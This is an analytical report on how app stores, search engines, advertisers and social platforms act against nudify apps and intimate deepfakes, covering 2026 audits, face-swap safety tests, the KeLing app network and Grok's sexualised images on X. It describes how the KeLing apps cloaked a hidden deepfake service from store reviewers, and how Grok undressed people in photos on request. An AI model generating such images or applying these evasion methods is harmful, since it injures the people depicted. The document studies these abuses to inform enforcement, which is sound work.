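# App Stores, Search Engines and Social Platforms as Enforcement Points Against AI Misuse

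## What app stores, search engines and social platforms can block

People usually find, install or pay for AI tools, and see what those tools produce, through app stores, search engines, advertising systems and social platforms. These services make up the distribution layer, which is distinct from the model and its developer. A company in that layer is a gatekeeper if it can refuse, remove or hide a tool or content. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta are among the largest gatekeepers. They can keep an abusive tool away from many people even when they had no part in building it, so victims, prosecutors and legislators keep turning to them.

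Much of the pressure on app stores, search engines and social platforms concerns intimate deepfakes, which are AI-made nude or sexual images or videos of real people who did not consent. Research papers also call them synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery. Since 2023, nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported students using AI to make sexual images of classmates, according to *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026), and there are at least 600 known victims. The companies also face demands over cloned voices and advertisements in which a faked celebrity recommends an investment.

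### From the model to the post

A man who wants to turn a photograph of a colleague into a nude picture needs an image model, though he may not know it. Closed models, such as Google's Gemini models, run only on their developer's servers. An open-weight model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, change and run on their own hardware. A developer can add safeguards to a closed model at any time, but cannot add them to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. People share those copies through model hubs, which are websites such as Hugging Face and Civitai that host downloadable models.

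A nudify app is an app, website or bot that turns an ordinary photo of a person into an intimate deepfake. Its operator handles the technical work, so the user only has to upload a photo and wait for the result. Operators rarely disclose which model they use. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) mapped eleven categories of technology behind these images and knew of no study that traces nudify apps back to their models, so the model's developer usually stays anonymous. The companies that provide services to operators are easier to identify. The paper cites an audit of 85 nudify websites by the Indicator, a news outlet, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them and that 53 let visitors sign in through Google.

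Some of the tools are dual-use apps, which their makers sell for harmless editing, such as face swapping, but which can also make intimate deepfakes. DeepSwap appeared at the top of MrDeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes, and was also available from Apple and Google.

The man now has to find the tool. For a phone app, Apple or Google decides whether it appears in the store. For a website, he may come through a search result, which Google or Microsoft ranks, or through an advertisement, which a company such as Meta accepts and displays. He may also follow a referral link that another user posted for a reward. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, tracked 34 nudify services that drew over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023, and it measured a 2,000% rise in their referral links within a year.

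Then he pays. The app store commonly handles payments made inside a phone app and keeps a commission. Payments on a website go through a card network, a service such as PayPal, or cryptocurrency. Finally, he posts the picture on a platform such as X, Reddit or Telegram, whose operator decides whether it stays up.

One company can own several of these steps. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results in replies on X, Musk's social platform. On 9 January 2026, X limited the chatbot on its platform to paying subscribers. Journalists soon found that free users could still get the same images from grok.com and the Grok phone app. Ding and colleagues rightly conclude that closing one of a model's interfaces leaves the others open.

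### Checks in advance and action after a complaint

Gatekeepers can act before a tool or an image reaches anyone, or they can wait until somebody complains. Most have powers of both sorts.

| Gatekeeper | Before anyone sees it | After a complaint or a discovery |
|---|---|---|
| App store | Review of the app and its updates; blocked search terms | Removal of the app; closure of the developer's account |
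| Search engine | Demotion of known sites; blocked search terms or warnings | Delisting |
| Advertising system | Advertiser verification; review of the advertisement | Removal of the advertisement; a ban on the advertiser |
| Social platform | Hash matching at upload; blocked search terms | Removal of the post; closure of the account |
| Payment company | Checks on new merchants | Refusal of further payments |

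Delisting removes a page or image from search results, but anyone with the address can still open it. Demotion, a milder measure, lowers a site's rank in search results without removing it. Advertiser verification checks the legal identity of whoever pays for an advertisement before it runs. This gives investigators a name but does not show whether the advertisement is honest. Hash matching compares a numerical fingerprint of an image with a shared list so that a platform can find and block copies. It works well for images that someone has already reported but cannot detect new ones.

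Advance checks can spare victims from having to discover and report an image themselves. One known weakness is the bait-and-switch, in which a developer shows the store's reviewers a harmless app and turns on the banned function after approval. However careful the initial review, a store can catch this only by retesting apps it has already approved.

### What the law asks of gatekeepers

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 largely lets companies decide how to use these powers. It followed two defamation cases that Zittrain (2006) recounts in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*. In 1991 a court found the online service CompuServe not liable because it considered CompuServe a distributor, much like a bookshop, that did not screen what it carried. In 1995 another court held the rival service Prodigy to the stricter standard for publishers because Prodigy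 did screen its message boards. Screening therefore increased a company's legal risk, and Section 230 removed that disincentive. According to PolicyRisk's *Protection for Private Blocking and Screening of Offensive Material*, which summarises the text in force in September 2026, services do not count as the publisher of what other people post and are protected from civil suits when they block objectionable material in good faith. Zittrain (2018) writes in *Zeran v. AOL essay* that the section "nearly entirely eliminated" platforms' liability under state common law for their users' bad acts. It does not cover federal criminal law, certain intellectual property claims or sex-trafficking claims, according to *Platform responsibility in the European Union*. An American app store therefore faces little legal risk from the developer if it removes a nudify app, or from the victim if it leaves the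 app up. The Take It Down Act of 2025 narrows that freedom by requiring platforms that host users' posts to remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours. Section 230 also covers only material that somebody else provides, so it fits a store's listing of another firm's app much better than a picture from a company's own chatbot.

Under the European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a hosting company could be liable if it knew of illegal content and left it up. The *Digital Services Act* (2022) keeps that rule, requires hosts to give people a way to report illegal content, and places heavier duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) confirms that app stores fall under the Act as a kind of online marketplace. The European Commission's list of very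 large services includes Apple's App Store, Google Play, Google Search and Bing. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT as a very large search engine, as MLex reported in *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026). Article 34 of the Act requires each of these services to assess the systemic risks from its design and use at least once a year, and before it launches a function likely to affect those risks critically. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable measures against them. Both articles prescribe a process and leave a company considerable room to decide what is enough, though the Commission can investigate and fine a company that does too little.

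### When a third party should have to enforce the law

The question of whether the law should compel gatekeepers to act at all predates the internet. In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) studied liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. His main examples were accountants and lawyers, whose help many frauds need. He set four conditions for imposing a duty on gatekeepers, which Zittrain quotes, and an app store meets some of them more easily than others.

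The case for a duty on app stores depends on there being "serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter," which here means that prosecuting the people who make and sell intimate deepfakes is not enough. There are signs that it isn't. Medeiros and colleagues found that many members of the forums they studied knew about the laws and did not worry about them. American legislatures have nonetheless aimed mostly at individuals. Of 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes that Ding and colleagues read, five explicitly target technology providers.

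The gatekeeper must also lack enough reason of its own to act. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, observes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. App stores do not fit this pattern neatly, because they can take a share of what a nudify app earns. They also have reputations to protect, and it is not obvious which interest is stronger. Showing that the condition holds would require evidence that stores, left alone, admit or keep apps they could have stopped.

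Blocking misuse reliably is difficult. Kraakman wanted gatekeepers able and willing to prevent misconduct "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers." To meet that standard, an app store would have to recognise a nudify app disguised as a face-swapping app, catch it again after a bait-and-switch, and leave the refused customer with no easy substitute. A store cannot do the last of these alone, because the customer can open a nudify website in the phone's browser. Zittrain described a similar problem with music piracy. Grokster, a file-sharing company, lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but its defeat had no practical effect on the spread of file-sharing software because newer programs had no central service for a court to shut down. An open-weight model running on a home computer also has no such service.

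The remaining condition is that legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman distinguishes bouncers, who turn people away on simple signs, from chaperones, who watch what a client does over a long relationship. Rejecting an app whose description promises to undress women is bouncer's work and takes almost no effort. Testing every photo editor with a clothed photograph, and again after each update, is much closer to chaperoning. Kraakman also counted the harm to innocent third parties, here the makers of legitimate photo editors, who would face slower reviews and occasional wrongful removals.

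### How much misuse a gate can stop

Kraakman's reliability condition sounds like a yes-or-no matter, but gates are usually partial, and a partial gate may still be worth having. A short formula separates the quantities involved:

fall in misuse = s × b × (1 − d)

Here s is the share of use that passes through the gate, b is the share of that use the gatekeeper blocks, and d is the share of blocked users who find another route. The variable d measures displacement, which occurs when blocked users or sellers move to another route instead of giving up.

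For illustration, if s = 0.6, b = 0.8 and d = 0.5, then 60 of every 100 uses of nudify tools go through the app store, which blocks 48 of them. Half of those blocked uses move elsewhere, so 24 disappear and total misuse falls by 24%. The store could truthfully announce that it had blocked 80% of the abuse on its service, even though total misuse fell by much less.

In the same example, closing other routes can produce a larger fall than perfecting the store's review. If the store blocked everything (b = 1), the fall would rise only to 30%. If search engines and payment companies closed enough of the other routes to bring d down to 0.25, the fall would reach 36% with no improvement in the store's review. The value of s also limits the fall, because the store cannot directly stop the 40 uses that never went through it.

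None of the three is easy to measure. The number of apps removed is a poor guide to b, since a store that deletes 40 of 50 nudify apps has achieved little if the other ten had most of the downloads. The value of d depends heavily on the number of interface-bound users, meaning people who can use a ready-made app or website but would not install and run a model. Medeiros and colleagues collected 282,154 comments from 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments from Reddit between June and November 2025. The model that 4chan users mentioned most for this purpose came up 1,049 times there and 18 times on Reddit, where links to commercial nudify apps were more common, with 54 in all. This suggests that removing apps would stop a large group of people, but its size cannot be estimated from a count of forum posts, many of them promotional. The group also changes over time, since members who wrote guides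 and answered beginners' questions on 4chan were linked to 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer became a creator.

Displacement can also be severe. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tracked three other forums after MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025 and found no sustained fall in deepfake activity on any of them, and in places a rise. This does not give a value for d, because the study's activity counts could not show which users had come from MrDeepFakes, and on one forum the increase began before the closure. The formula also assumes that a displaced user makes as many images by the new route as by the old one. Where the new route is slower, costs more or gives worse pictures, the formula somewhat understates the benefit of a gate.

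## Nudify apps in the Apple and Google stores

Apple and Google both prohibited nudify apps at the start of 2026. Google Play barred apps "that claim to undress people or see through clothing," along with sexual content in general. Apple relied on a broader rule against material that is "overtly sexual or pornographic" or "just plain creepy." Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) quotes both rules and counts 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store that seemed to break them.

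### Three audits in 2026

The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), a research group run by the nonprofit Campaign for Accountability, made that count in January. It looked for apps that could alter an ordinary photograph of a woman to show her with little or no clothing. Thirty-eight of the apps were in both stores, so the 102 listings came to 64 different apps, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Investigation finds dozens of AI "nudify" apps operating across the App Store*. Apple said it had removed 28 of them and warned other developers, according to TTP's *Broken Promises*. Google removed more than two dozen.

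In April, the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* examined how a user would come across such an app. Testers opened new accounts on an iPhone and an Android phone and searched for seven terms: "nudify," "undress," "deepfake," "deepnude," "adult AI," "face swap" and "AI NSFW." They downloaded the first ten apps from each search, including sponsored ones, and tried them on AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. They asked photo editors and video generators to undress the woman, and face-swapping apps to put her face on a naked body.

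Many apps came up in more than one search, which left 46 different apps on Apple's store and 49 on Google's. Eighteen of Apple's (39%) and 20 of Google's (41%) could undress the woman. Grok came first in several searches, but TTP left it out because the app refused these requests.

The stores also led the testers to more of these apps. Autocomplete suggested search terms they had not thought of, and several of those turned up more nudify apps. In three of the seven Apple searches, the top result was an advertisement for an app that could make a nude image. Apple sells and places every advertisement in its store. Google's results for "adult AI" and "AI NSFW" included a row of sponsored apps, one of which advertised a template for removing the clothes from "a photo of a real person." These findings seem more damaging than the count of apps, because a developer can fool a reviewer, but the companies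 run their own search and advertising systems and both have rules against sexual advertisements. Both companies had another chance to check the advertised apps when they sold the advertisements, and they missed what the testers found in minutes.

TTP defines undressing broadly. It counts "scantily clad" results as well as nudes, and it treats a bikini picture as a breach of Google's rule against degrading people. Some developers disagree. Kindroid, a companion app that refused a topless picture and then supplied one in a bikini, told TTP that "swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition." The lawyer for Reface, a popular face-swapping app, said Google had investigated it after the January report and found it fully compliant. A faked bikini picture of a classmate can still humiliate her, but the 40% is not the share of apps that produce full nudes. On the other hand, the testers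 used only free features, so they will have missed some apps that undress people only for paying customers.

After TTP and Bloomberg News shared the April findings, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. Some developers changed their products instead. DreamFace and RemakeFace both produced topless images in January, but by April they produced nothing more revealing than a bikini. A developer in Tokyo, whose chat app passed image requests to Grok's maker xAI, said he "had no idea" it could produce such pictures and tightened the settings. These developers seem careless rather than dishonest, since a complaint was enough to make them act.

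### What a 13-year-old could download

In July, San Francisco demanded that Apple and Google remove nudify apps, and in October the Tech Transparency Project (TTP) published its third audit. TTP's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026) describes tests on four accounts, two with each company, all in the name of a 13-year-old American boy. One account with each company had parental controls that limited it to apps rated for his age and required a parent to approve every download. The testers ran 14 searches on each account and tried the first 15 apps that came up.

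By this time both stores had blocked searches for "nudify," "undress," "deepnude" and "deepfake," and Apple had also blocked "AI NSFW." Searches for two of April's terms, "face swap" and "adult AI," still worked in both stores, as did searches for vaguer terms such as "AI video generator," "AI photo editor," "AI clothes" and "AI kiss." Across the four accounts, the testers reached 135 apps that could undress a woman or put her into a sexual video. Both stores also showed advertisements for nudify apps to the boy.

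Blocking a search term takes a store almost no effort, and it probably stops some people who type exactly what they want and give up when nothing appears. But the apps stay in the store, and users can find them with other search terms, which is displacement within a single gatekeeper's service. The stores can't extend blocking much further, because many people with no bad intentions search for terms like "AI photo editor."

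Parental controls blocked fewer of the apps than a parent would expect. The restricted Apple account still got 24 of them and the restricted Google account got 51, according to Bot Mutiny's *Researchers' 13-Year-Old Test Accounts Downloaded 135 'Nudify' Apps From Apple and Google* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. The controls rely on age ratings, which are based on what developers say about their own apps. If a developer leaves out the sexual function, the app gets a rating for children and passes the parental filter. Parents who have to approve the download see the same rating, so the approval step adds little protection.

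The April audit had found the same weakness. Thirty-one of the nudify apps it covered had ratings suitable for minors, and one face-swapping app that accepted nude pictures was rated for all ages. Google replied that the International Age Rating Coalition, an outside body, sets the ratings on Google Play. The coalition does issue the ratings, but Google still decides whether to rely on untested ones.

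Removing an app from the store stops new downloads, but existing users keep the tool. When Apple and Google took down apps during the October audit, the copies on the test phones kept working.

### What the download totals count

Each audit came with a download total and a revenue total from an analytics firm. They make good headlines and are easy to misread.

| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
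| What TTP examined | Apps across both stores | First 10 results for 7 terms | First 15 results for 14 terms, on four accounts |
| Nudify apps found | 55 Google, 47 Apple | 20 Google, 18 Apple | 135 in all |
| Downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |

The table's totals fall by a third between January and April and then rise elevenfold by October, but these changes are not evidence that abuse fell or rose. TTP changed its search terms and the number of results it tested, so each total describes a different set of apps. The October searches included "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator," which bring up some of the most popular general editing apps in the world. The average app in the January count had about 11 million downloads, and the average app in October had about 41 million.

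Download totals also don't measure how people used the apps. Someone who installed a face-swapping app to appear in a film scene counts the same as someone who installed it to humiliate a colleague, or someone who opened it once and deleted it. A person who made 500 abusive images with one app still counts once. The totals do show how many people have had a capable tool on their phones, which matters for judging how much harm a filter could prevent, but they can't be used to estimate how many intimate deepfakes people made.

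The same caution applies to the revenue figures, since most of the $3.9 billion presumably came from ordinary editing. That makes the conflict of interest created by the stores' commission worse in one respect, because a store loses much more revenue by expelling a popular photo editor than by expelling an app that only undresses people.

### Face-swapping apps that promise nothing sexual

TTP mainly used search terms that someone looking for sexual images might use. For *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) searched both stores for an innocent term, "face swap," and collected 420 apps, ignoring the advertisements. They wanted to know how many of these dual-use apps had any safeguard against making a nude image of a chosen person.

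The researchers could not use most of the 420 apps to answer the question. They dropped 165 because users could not supply both the face and the picture of the body it goes onto. Some of those had no face-swapping function, and others offered only the developer's templates. The researchers dropped another 100 that had disappeared from the store, crashed, were outdated, or were not in English. That left 155 apps, 85 from Apple and 70 from Google.

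The researchers tested each app by hand with four pairs of AI-generated pictures. Each pair had one picture of a clothed person and one of a nude body, onto which the app was to put the clothed person's face. The pairs covered a man and a woman with light skin and a man and a woman with dark skin, because earlier research had found that nudity detectors perform unevenly across these groups. The researchers paid for a subscription or credits where an app required it. They used only each app's interface, uploading two pictures and pressing the button, and did not try to trick any app.

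| Result over the four pairs | Apple | Google | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed every nude swap | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) | 109 (70%) |
| Refused some | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| Refused all | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |

Some apps warned users against uploading explicit pictures and then carried out the swap anyway. Popular apps were no safer than obscure ones, which suggests that the stores did not review the most-used apps more closely. Of the 16 apps that refused only some swaps, eight failed only on a person with dark skin. Reface, whose Android version has more than 100 million installs, failed on the man with dark skin.

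The researchers also read the apps' store descriptions, none of which mentioned nudity or undressing. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* quotes a typical opening from one of the unsafe apps: "Want to make your friends laugh?" Daffalla and her colleagues sorted the apps by advertised use, such as entertainment or swapping faces with celebrities or friends, and found no significant link between that use and whether an app was safe.

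This is a serious problem for any ban that depends on marketing. Google's rule against apps that "claim to undress people" would not catch any of the 109 based on their descriptions. Blocking search terms fails for the same reason, because their listings use harmless words. Such bans have probably had some effect, since developers who once advertised undressing openly have good reason to stop. But a developer can comply by rewriting the listing without changing the app.

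Suggestive marketing can also move to where store reviewers don't look. One app in the study had a tutorial screen, visible only after installation, that invited users to put a face "wherever your imagination dares" and promised not to judge. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* describes ads on Meta's platforms that promised to turn any photo into a pornographic video. Some led to a face-swapping app with more than 100,000 downloads on Google Play.

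### A rule about what the app produces

Daffalla and colleagues conclude that stores and lawmakers should require safety filters in dual-use image apps. Such a filter checks the picture a user uploads, or the one the app has made, and blocks it if it shows nudity. A check on the output doesn't depend on how the app made the picture, so it would cover face swapping, replacing clothing in a selected area, and typed requests to undress someone.

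Thirty apps refused every nude swap, which shows that small developers can block them. Testing also takes modest resources. A small academic team checked 155 apps by hand, with four swaps each, and the unsafe apps that charged for the feature asked about $5.50 on average. The worry that testing photo editors would turn a store's reviewers into Kraakman's chaperones therefore looks somewhat exaggerated for the first test, though it still applies to repeating the test after every update.

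The gap between the stores is some evidence that a rule on generative AI apps makes a difference. Google already required apps with generative AI to block prohibited content, while Apple had no rule specific to such apps, and the researchers suggest this as one possible reason why Apple's share of unsafe apps was higher. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.012), but the stores differ in many other ways, and the study can't separate the rule's effect from the effects of those differences. Google's rule seems to help a little, but nobody tests whether apps comply with it, and 59% of the apps under it allowed every nude swap.

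Mandatory filters have drawbacks. A filter that works worse on dark skin protects some victims less than others, so a store would have to test for that too. Filters will also refuse some legitimate pictures, including nudes of adults who want to edit images of themselves, although the stores already ban most such material. The strongest objection is that a filter rule relies on the developer to keep the filter on after the store's review. The careless developers in TTP's audits would probably do so, but someone whose business is selling intimate deepfakes would not.

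Of the 70 Android apps tested, only three came from developers in the United States, and the most common locations were India and China. This gives the stores one advantage over national law, since Google can remove the apps in an afternoon, while an American prosecutor would struggle to reach most of the developers.

### The KeLing Technology network

In November 2026, *Hundreds of Mundane AI Apps Are Hiding Sexually Abusive Deepfake Features* (WIRED, 2026) reported on a network of more than 400 connected apps and domains, many of which posed as language tutors, workout coaches or tools for decorating pet photographs to get past review. Under certain conditions, they opened a hidden service that made sexual deepfakes from users' photographs, including scenes of sexual violence. WIRED linked the network to Chinese developers and KeLing Technology Limited, a company registered in Hong Kong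 that did not reply to its questions.

Much of the evidence came from Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, who took some of the apps apart to see how they worked. Bouchaud's *Advertised by Design* (2026) traced 444 app records through the settings of the websites behind them, though the apps were not necessarily all in the stores at the same time. On 11 September, 27 were available on Google Play and 21 on Apple's store. The Google Play apps had more than 350,000 downloads in total, and many were rated for all ages. That download total is tiny beside TTP's 5.5 billion, but it is a better indication of abuse because the network built these apps around the hidden service. Even so, some people who downloaded the apps may have seen only the pet pictures.

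The deception depended on keeping the sexual material out of the app itself. An app can display a web page inside its own window, and the developer can change that page at any time without sending the store an update. Once installed, these apps sent the operator's server details such as the user's language and how the user had arrived. The server then instructed the app to show either the harmless version or the sexual one. Bouchaud could not establish every condition that determined which version appeared, but arriving through one of the network's advertisements on Facebook or Instagram apparently triggered the sexual one.

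One of the apps, Viefur, appeared in the App Store as a service that turned pets into human-looking portraits and sold 130 digital coins for about $4. The hidden version had its own currency, called diamonds, and dozens of pornographic templates into which users could insert a real person.

It isn't surprising that review before listing missed this. A reviewer opens the submitted app without first clicking on a sexual advertisement, and so sees the pet portraits. The app's own files contain no pornography, because it is all on the server. Apple told WIRED that the apps complied with its rules when it reviewed them and that the developers later replaced the approved web content.

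Apple describes a bait-and-switch, in which the developer replaces a harmless page with a pornographic one. A reviewer who opens the app again a month later will see the change. Bouchaud describes a method that is harder to catch, in which the server chooses a version for each visitor, so a reviewer can come back every week and see only pet portraits. Both accounts may be true of the same app at different times. Retesting would catch the second method only if the store's testers also followed the advertisements or examined what the app could be told to load.

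The researchers uncovered the network by following the links in thousands of explicit video advertisements on Meta's platforms and then looking for other apps and domains that shared the same technical traces. Maël Le Touz of the security firm Infoblox found almost 500 linked domains this way. Seen one at a time, the apps looked like unrelated small products, and Apple's reviewers would not ordinarily see the advertisements on Meta's systems that exposed them.

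All three companies had acted against parts of the network, at different times and with different information.

- WIRED found that Google had removed most of the apps before its reporters got in touch. One of them, DiffAI, had passed 100,000 downloads on Google Play, and Google took it down only shortly before. Google did not comment.
- Apple removed 19 apps, Viefur among them, after WIRED asked about the network and supplied a list of domains. It added that over the previous year it had suspended tens of thousands of apps for bait-and-switch tactics.
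- Meta said it had banned KeLing Technology from advertising in 2025, when the company ignored a cease-and-desist letter. After receiving WIRED's list it took action against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising.

Meta's 2025 ban evidently did not keep the network off its platforms. AI Forensics counted more than 84,000 advertisements since January 2026 that matched the network's pattern, and Bouchaud found that they ran under false payer names. Banning a company by name achieves little if it can return under another, and this problem recurs in Meta's wider record on nudify advertisements.

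Apple's tens of thousands of suspensions show that it catches a great deal of deception, but the figure presumably covers every kind of bait-and-switch, not just nudify apps. It also doesn't include how long the apps were available before Apple noticed. Nobody can work out what share of nudify apps Apple blocks without knowing how many it missed. The 19 removals came from a journalist's list.

At its busiest, in spring 2026, the operator was registering about 30 new app websites a week. Not all of those would have become apps in a store, but Apple's 19 removals amount to less than a week of registrations, and WIRED saw similar apps and advertisements still appearing as it finished its report. Losing an app was a routine business expense for this seller, so removing apps one by one would make the business unprofitable only if it happened very quickly.

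Withholding operators' earnings may work better than removing their apps. According to WIRED, people could pay for the explicit images through Apple Pay and Google Pay, so Apple and Google were handling payments for a service that their own reviewers had never seen. Katie Paul, who directs TTP, told WIRED that the companies should answer questions about where the money goes. An operator can replace an app in a week, but would be hurt much more if a store withheld the earnings of every app the store had linked to the network. None of the companies told WIRED that it had withheld earnings this way.

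### Apple's October rules and the developers who lose their accounts

Apple changed its review guidelines on 16 October 2026, three days after TTP asked it to comment on the audit of teenagers' accounts. The new guidelines prohibit apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tighten the ban on hidden or dormant features so that it clearly covers the bait-and-switch. Apps that host users' posts must deal with intimate images made without consent, including those made with AI.

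Apple said in its announcement that its rules had long prohibited all of this. Michael Tsai, a software developer who writes about Apple, thought this was significant. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) argues that a stronger rule changes little because App Review can't prevent a bait-and-switch and can only punish one afterward. This is true of the KeLing network, whose operator was deliberately breaking the old rules and would break any new ones.

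The change could matter more for dual-use apps, because a rule about what an app generates does not depend on how the app describes itself. Daffalla and her colleagues had exposed reliance on those descriptions as a gap. The rule's effect will depend on how Apple interprets "generate." On a strict reading, a face-swapping app breaks the rule if it allows nude swaps at all, which by the May figures would put 80% of the tested Apple apps at risk. On a lenient reading, the rule covers only apps meant for creating nude images, and most of those apps would be safe.

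Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run App Review, thinks developers are not being told what they did wrong. In a post that Tsai quotes, he says he wrote the guidelines himself and "kept them gray on purpose," so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps and bad actors could not argue their way around the text. He thinks this was fair only as long as reviewers told developers what was wrong. He writes that "the gray area becomes a trap" if Apple explains itself poorly and a developer who misunderstands can have all their apps removed.

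Shoemaker's example is the developer of an AI photo app whose account Apple closed under section 3.2(f) of its developer terms, which Apple applies to a pattern of manipulative or misleading behaviour. Apple's letter listed the kinds of conduct the section can cover, but Shoemaker says the developer had done none of them. He also says the letter did not identify the app, the version, the date or any evidence, which would leave a developer with very little to respond to.

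Shoemaker also objects to App Review deciding which accounts to close. He says that in his time a separate fraud team closed accounts under this section, and only for offenses such as payment fraud and manipulated ratings. Since about mid-2026, he has seen App Review close them directly, with no sign that anyone else checks its decisions. Reviewers who are tired of a developer's tenth resubmission therefore also decide whether that developer is dishonest.

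This account comes from one former insider, who relies on a single case and his own observation and gives no count of wrongful closures. He also says the practice began months before the October rules, so those rules can't have caused it. Still, the complaint is plausible, and it matches the harm to innocent third parties that Kraakman wanted counted. Pressure on Apple to act against nudify apps gives its reviewers reason to be strict with photo editors, and they can't easily tell honest developers of those apps from dishonest ones.

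Closing accounts also does the most harm to honest developers, who usually have one account with years of work, reviews and paying customers attached to it. Bouchaud described the KeLing network as one operator behind hundreds of disposable apps and domains, and an operator like that plans to lose them. If Apple's letters named the app and the function at fault, honest developers could fix it or contest the finding, and sellers like KeLing would learn little they didn't already know.

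## Apple's private warning to Grok and X

Apple dealt more patiently with Elon Musk's company xAI than with the developer in Shoemaker's example. In January 2026 Apple twice rejected updates to xAI's Grok app because the chatbot was undressing people in images, warned that it might remove the app, and then approved a later version. The public learned of this only in April, when NBC News obtained a letter that Apple had sent to three US senators.

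### How many images Grok made

X introduced the image-editing feature on 29 December 2025. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that the feature let a user make and publish an intimate deepfake with a single request.

Use of Grok to make images surged on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The totals come from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X.

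To estimate how many were sexual, the reporters then ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, instead drew a random sample of 20,000 images. It classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised and estimated from this that about three million of the 4.6 million images Grok had made were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

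The two estimates are closer than they look. CCDH counted men and children as well as women, and its figure for women alone was almost two million, according to an Independent article carried by Newswav. But Particle News' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess consent. CCDH also counted any picture of a person in swimwear, which would include Musk's picture of himself. Three million is therefore too high as a count of intimate deepfakes, though nobody knows by how much.

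CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less reliable because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could make it wrong by about a fifth in either direction, not counting any mistakes in judging age from a picture.

### The senators' demand and Apple's reply

On 9 January, Senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok until Musk had dealt with the problem. Their argument, set out in Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, relied on the companies' claims in court and in public that their stores are safer than downloading apps directly. The senators wrote that leaving Grok up would "make a mockery of your moderation practices." They also noted how quickly both companies had removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland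 Security.

By then, X had limited image requests on its platform to paying users. Wyden told NBC News that the change made users "pay for the privilege of producing horrific images," as quoted in PhoneArena's *The disturbing reason why lawmakers want Apple, Google to remove X*.

Apple did not comment publicly. It replied to the senators on 30 January, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. Apple told them that it had contacted the teams behind both apps after complaints and news coverage, found both in breach of its guidelines, and demanded a plan for better moderation. The longest published extract is in 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*, and it gives this order of events:

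1. xAI submitted an update to Grok, and Apple rejected it because the changes "didn't go far enough."
2. xAI submitted revised versions of both apps. Apple accepted X but rejected Grok again, this time warning that it could remove the app.
3. After more discussion and more changes, Apple approved a later version of Grok.

Apple judged that X had "substantially resolved its violations" and that Grok had "substantially improved," a lower standard. The extract has no details on how Apple tested either app or what Grok could still do when Apple approved it.

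### Google left Grok in its store

Google's Play policy bars "non-consensual sexual content created via deepfake or similar technology," a rule that fitted the case almost exactly. On 12 January, Ars Technica's *Apps like Grok are explicitly banned under Google’s rules* reported that Google had declined to say why Grok was still available or still rated Teen. Two days later, 28 organisations wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to ask for a ban, according to UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations* (2026).

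Google left the apps up. It may have pressed xAI in private, as Apple did, but no letter like Apple's has become public. The only visible change on Google Play came months later in South Korea, where the X app's age rating rose to 19 and over. Jessica Tsai (2026), in *X app age rating raised to 19+ on South Korean Google Play*, linked this to X's decision to permit consensual adult content and to its inclusion of Grok. A higher rating may keep some teenagers away from the app, but it doesn't stop adult users from altering photographs of women.

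### Whether Apple's threat changed Grok

MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* goes beyond the evidence when it calls Apple "the instigator of the changes" that xAI made in January. The account of events comes from Apple, which was answering senators who had accused it of ignoring the problem, and the published extracts don't date either rejection.

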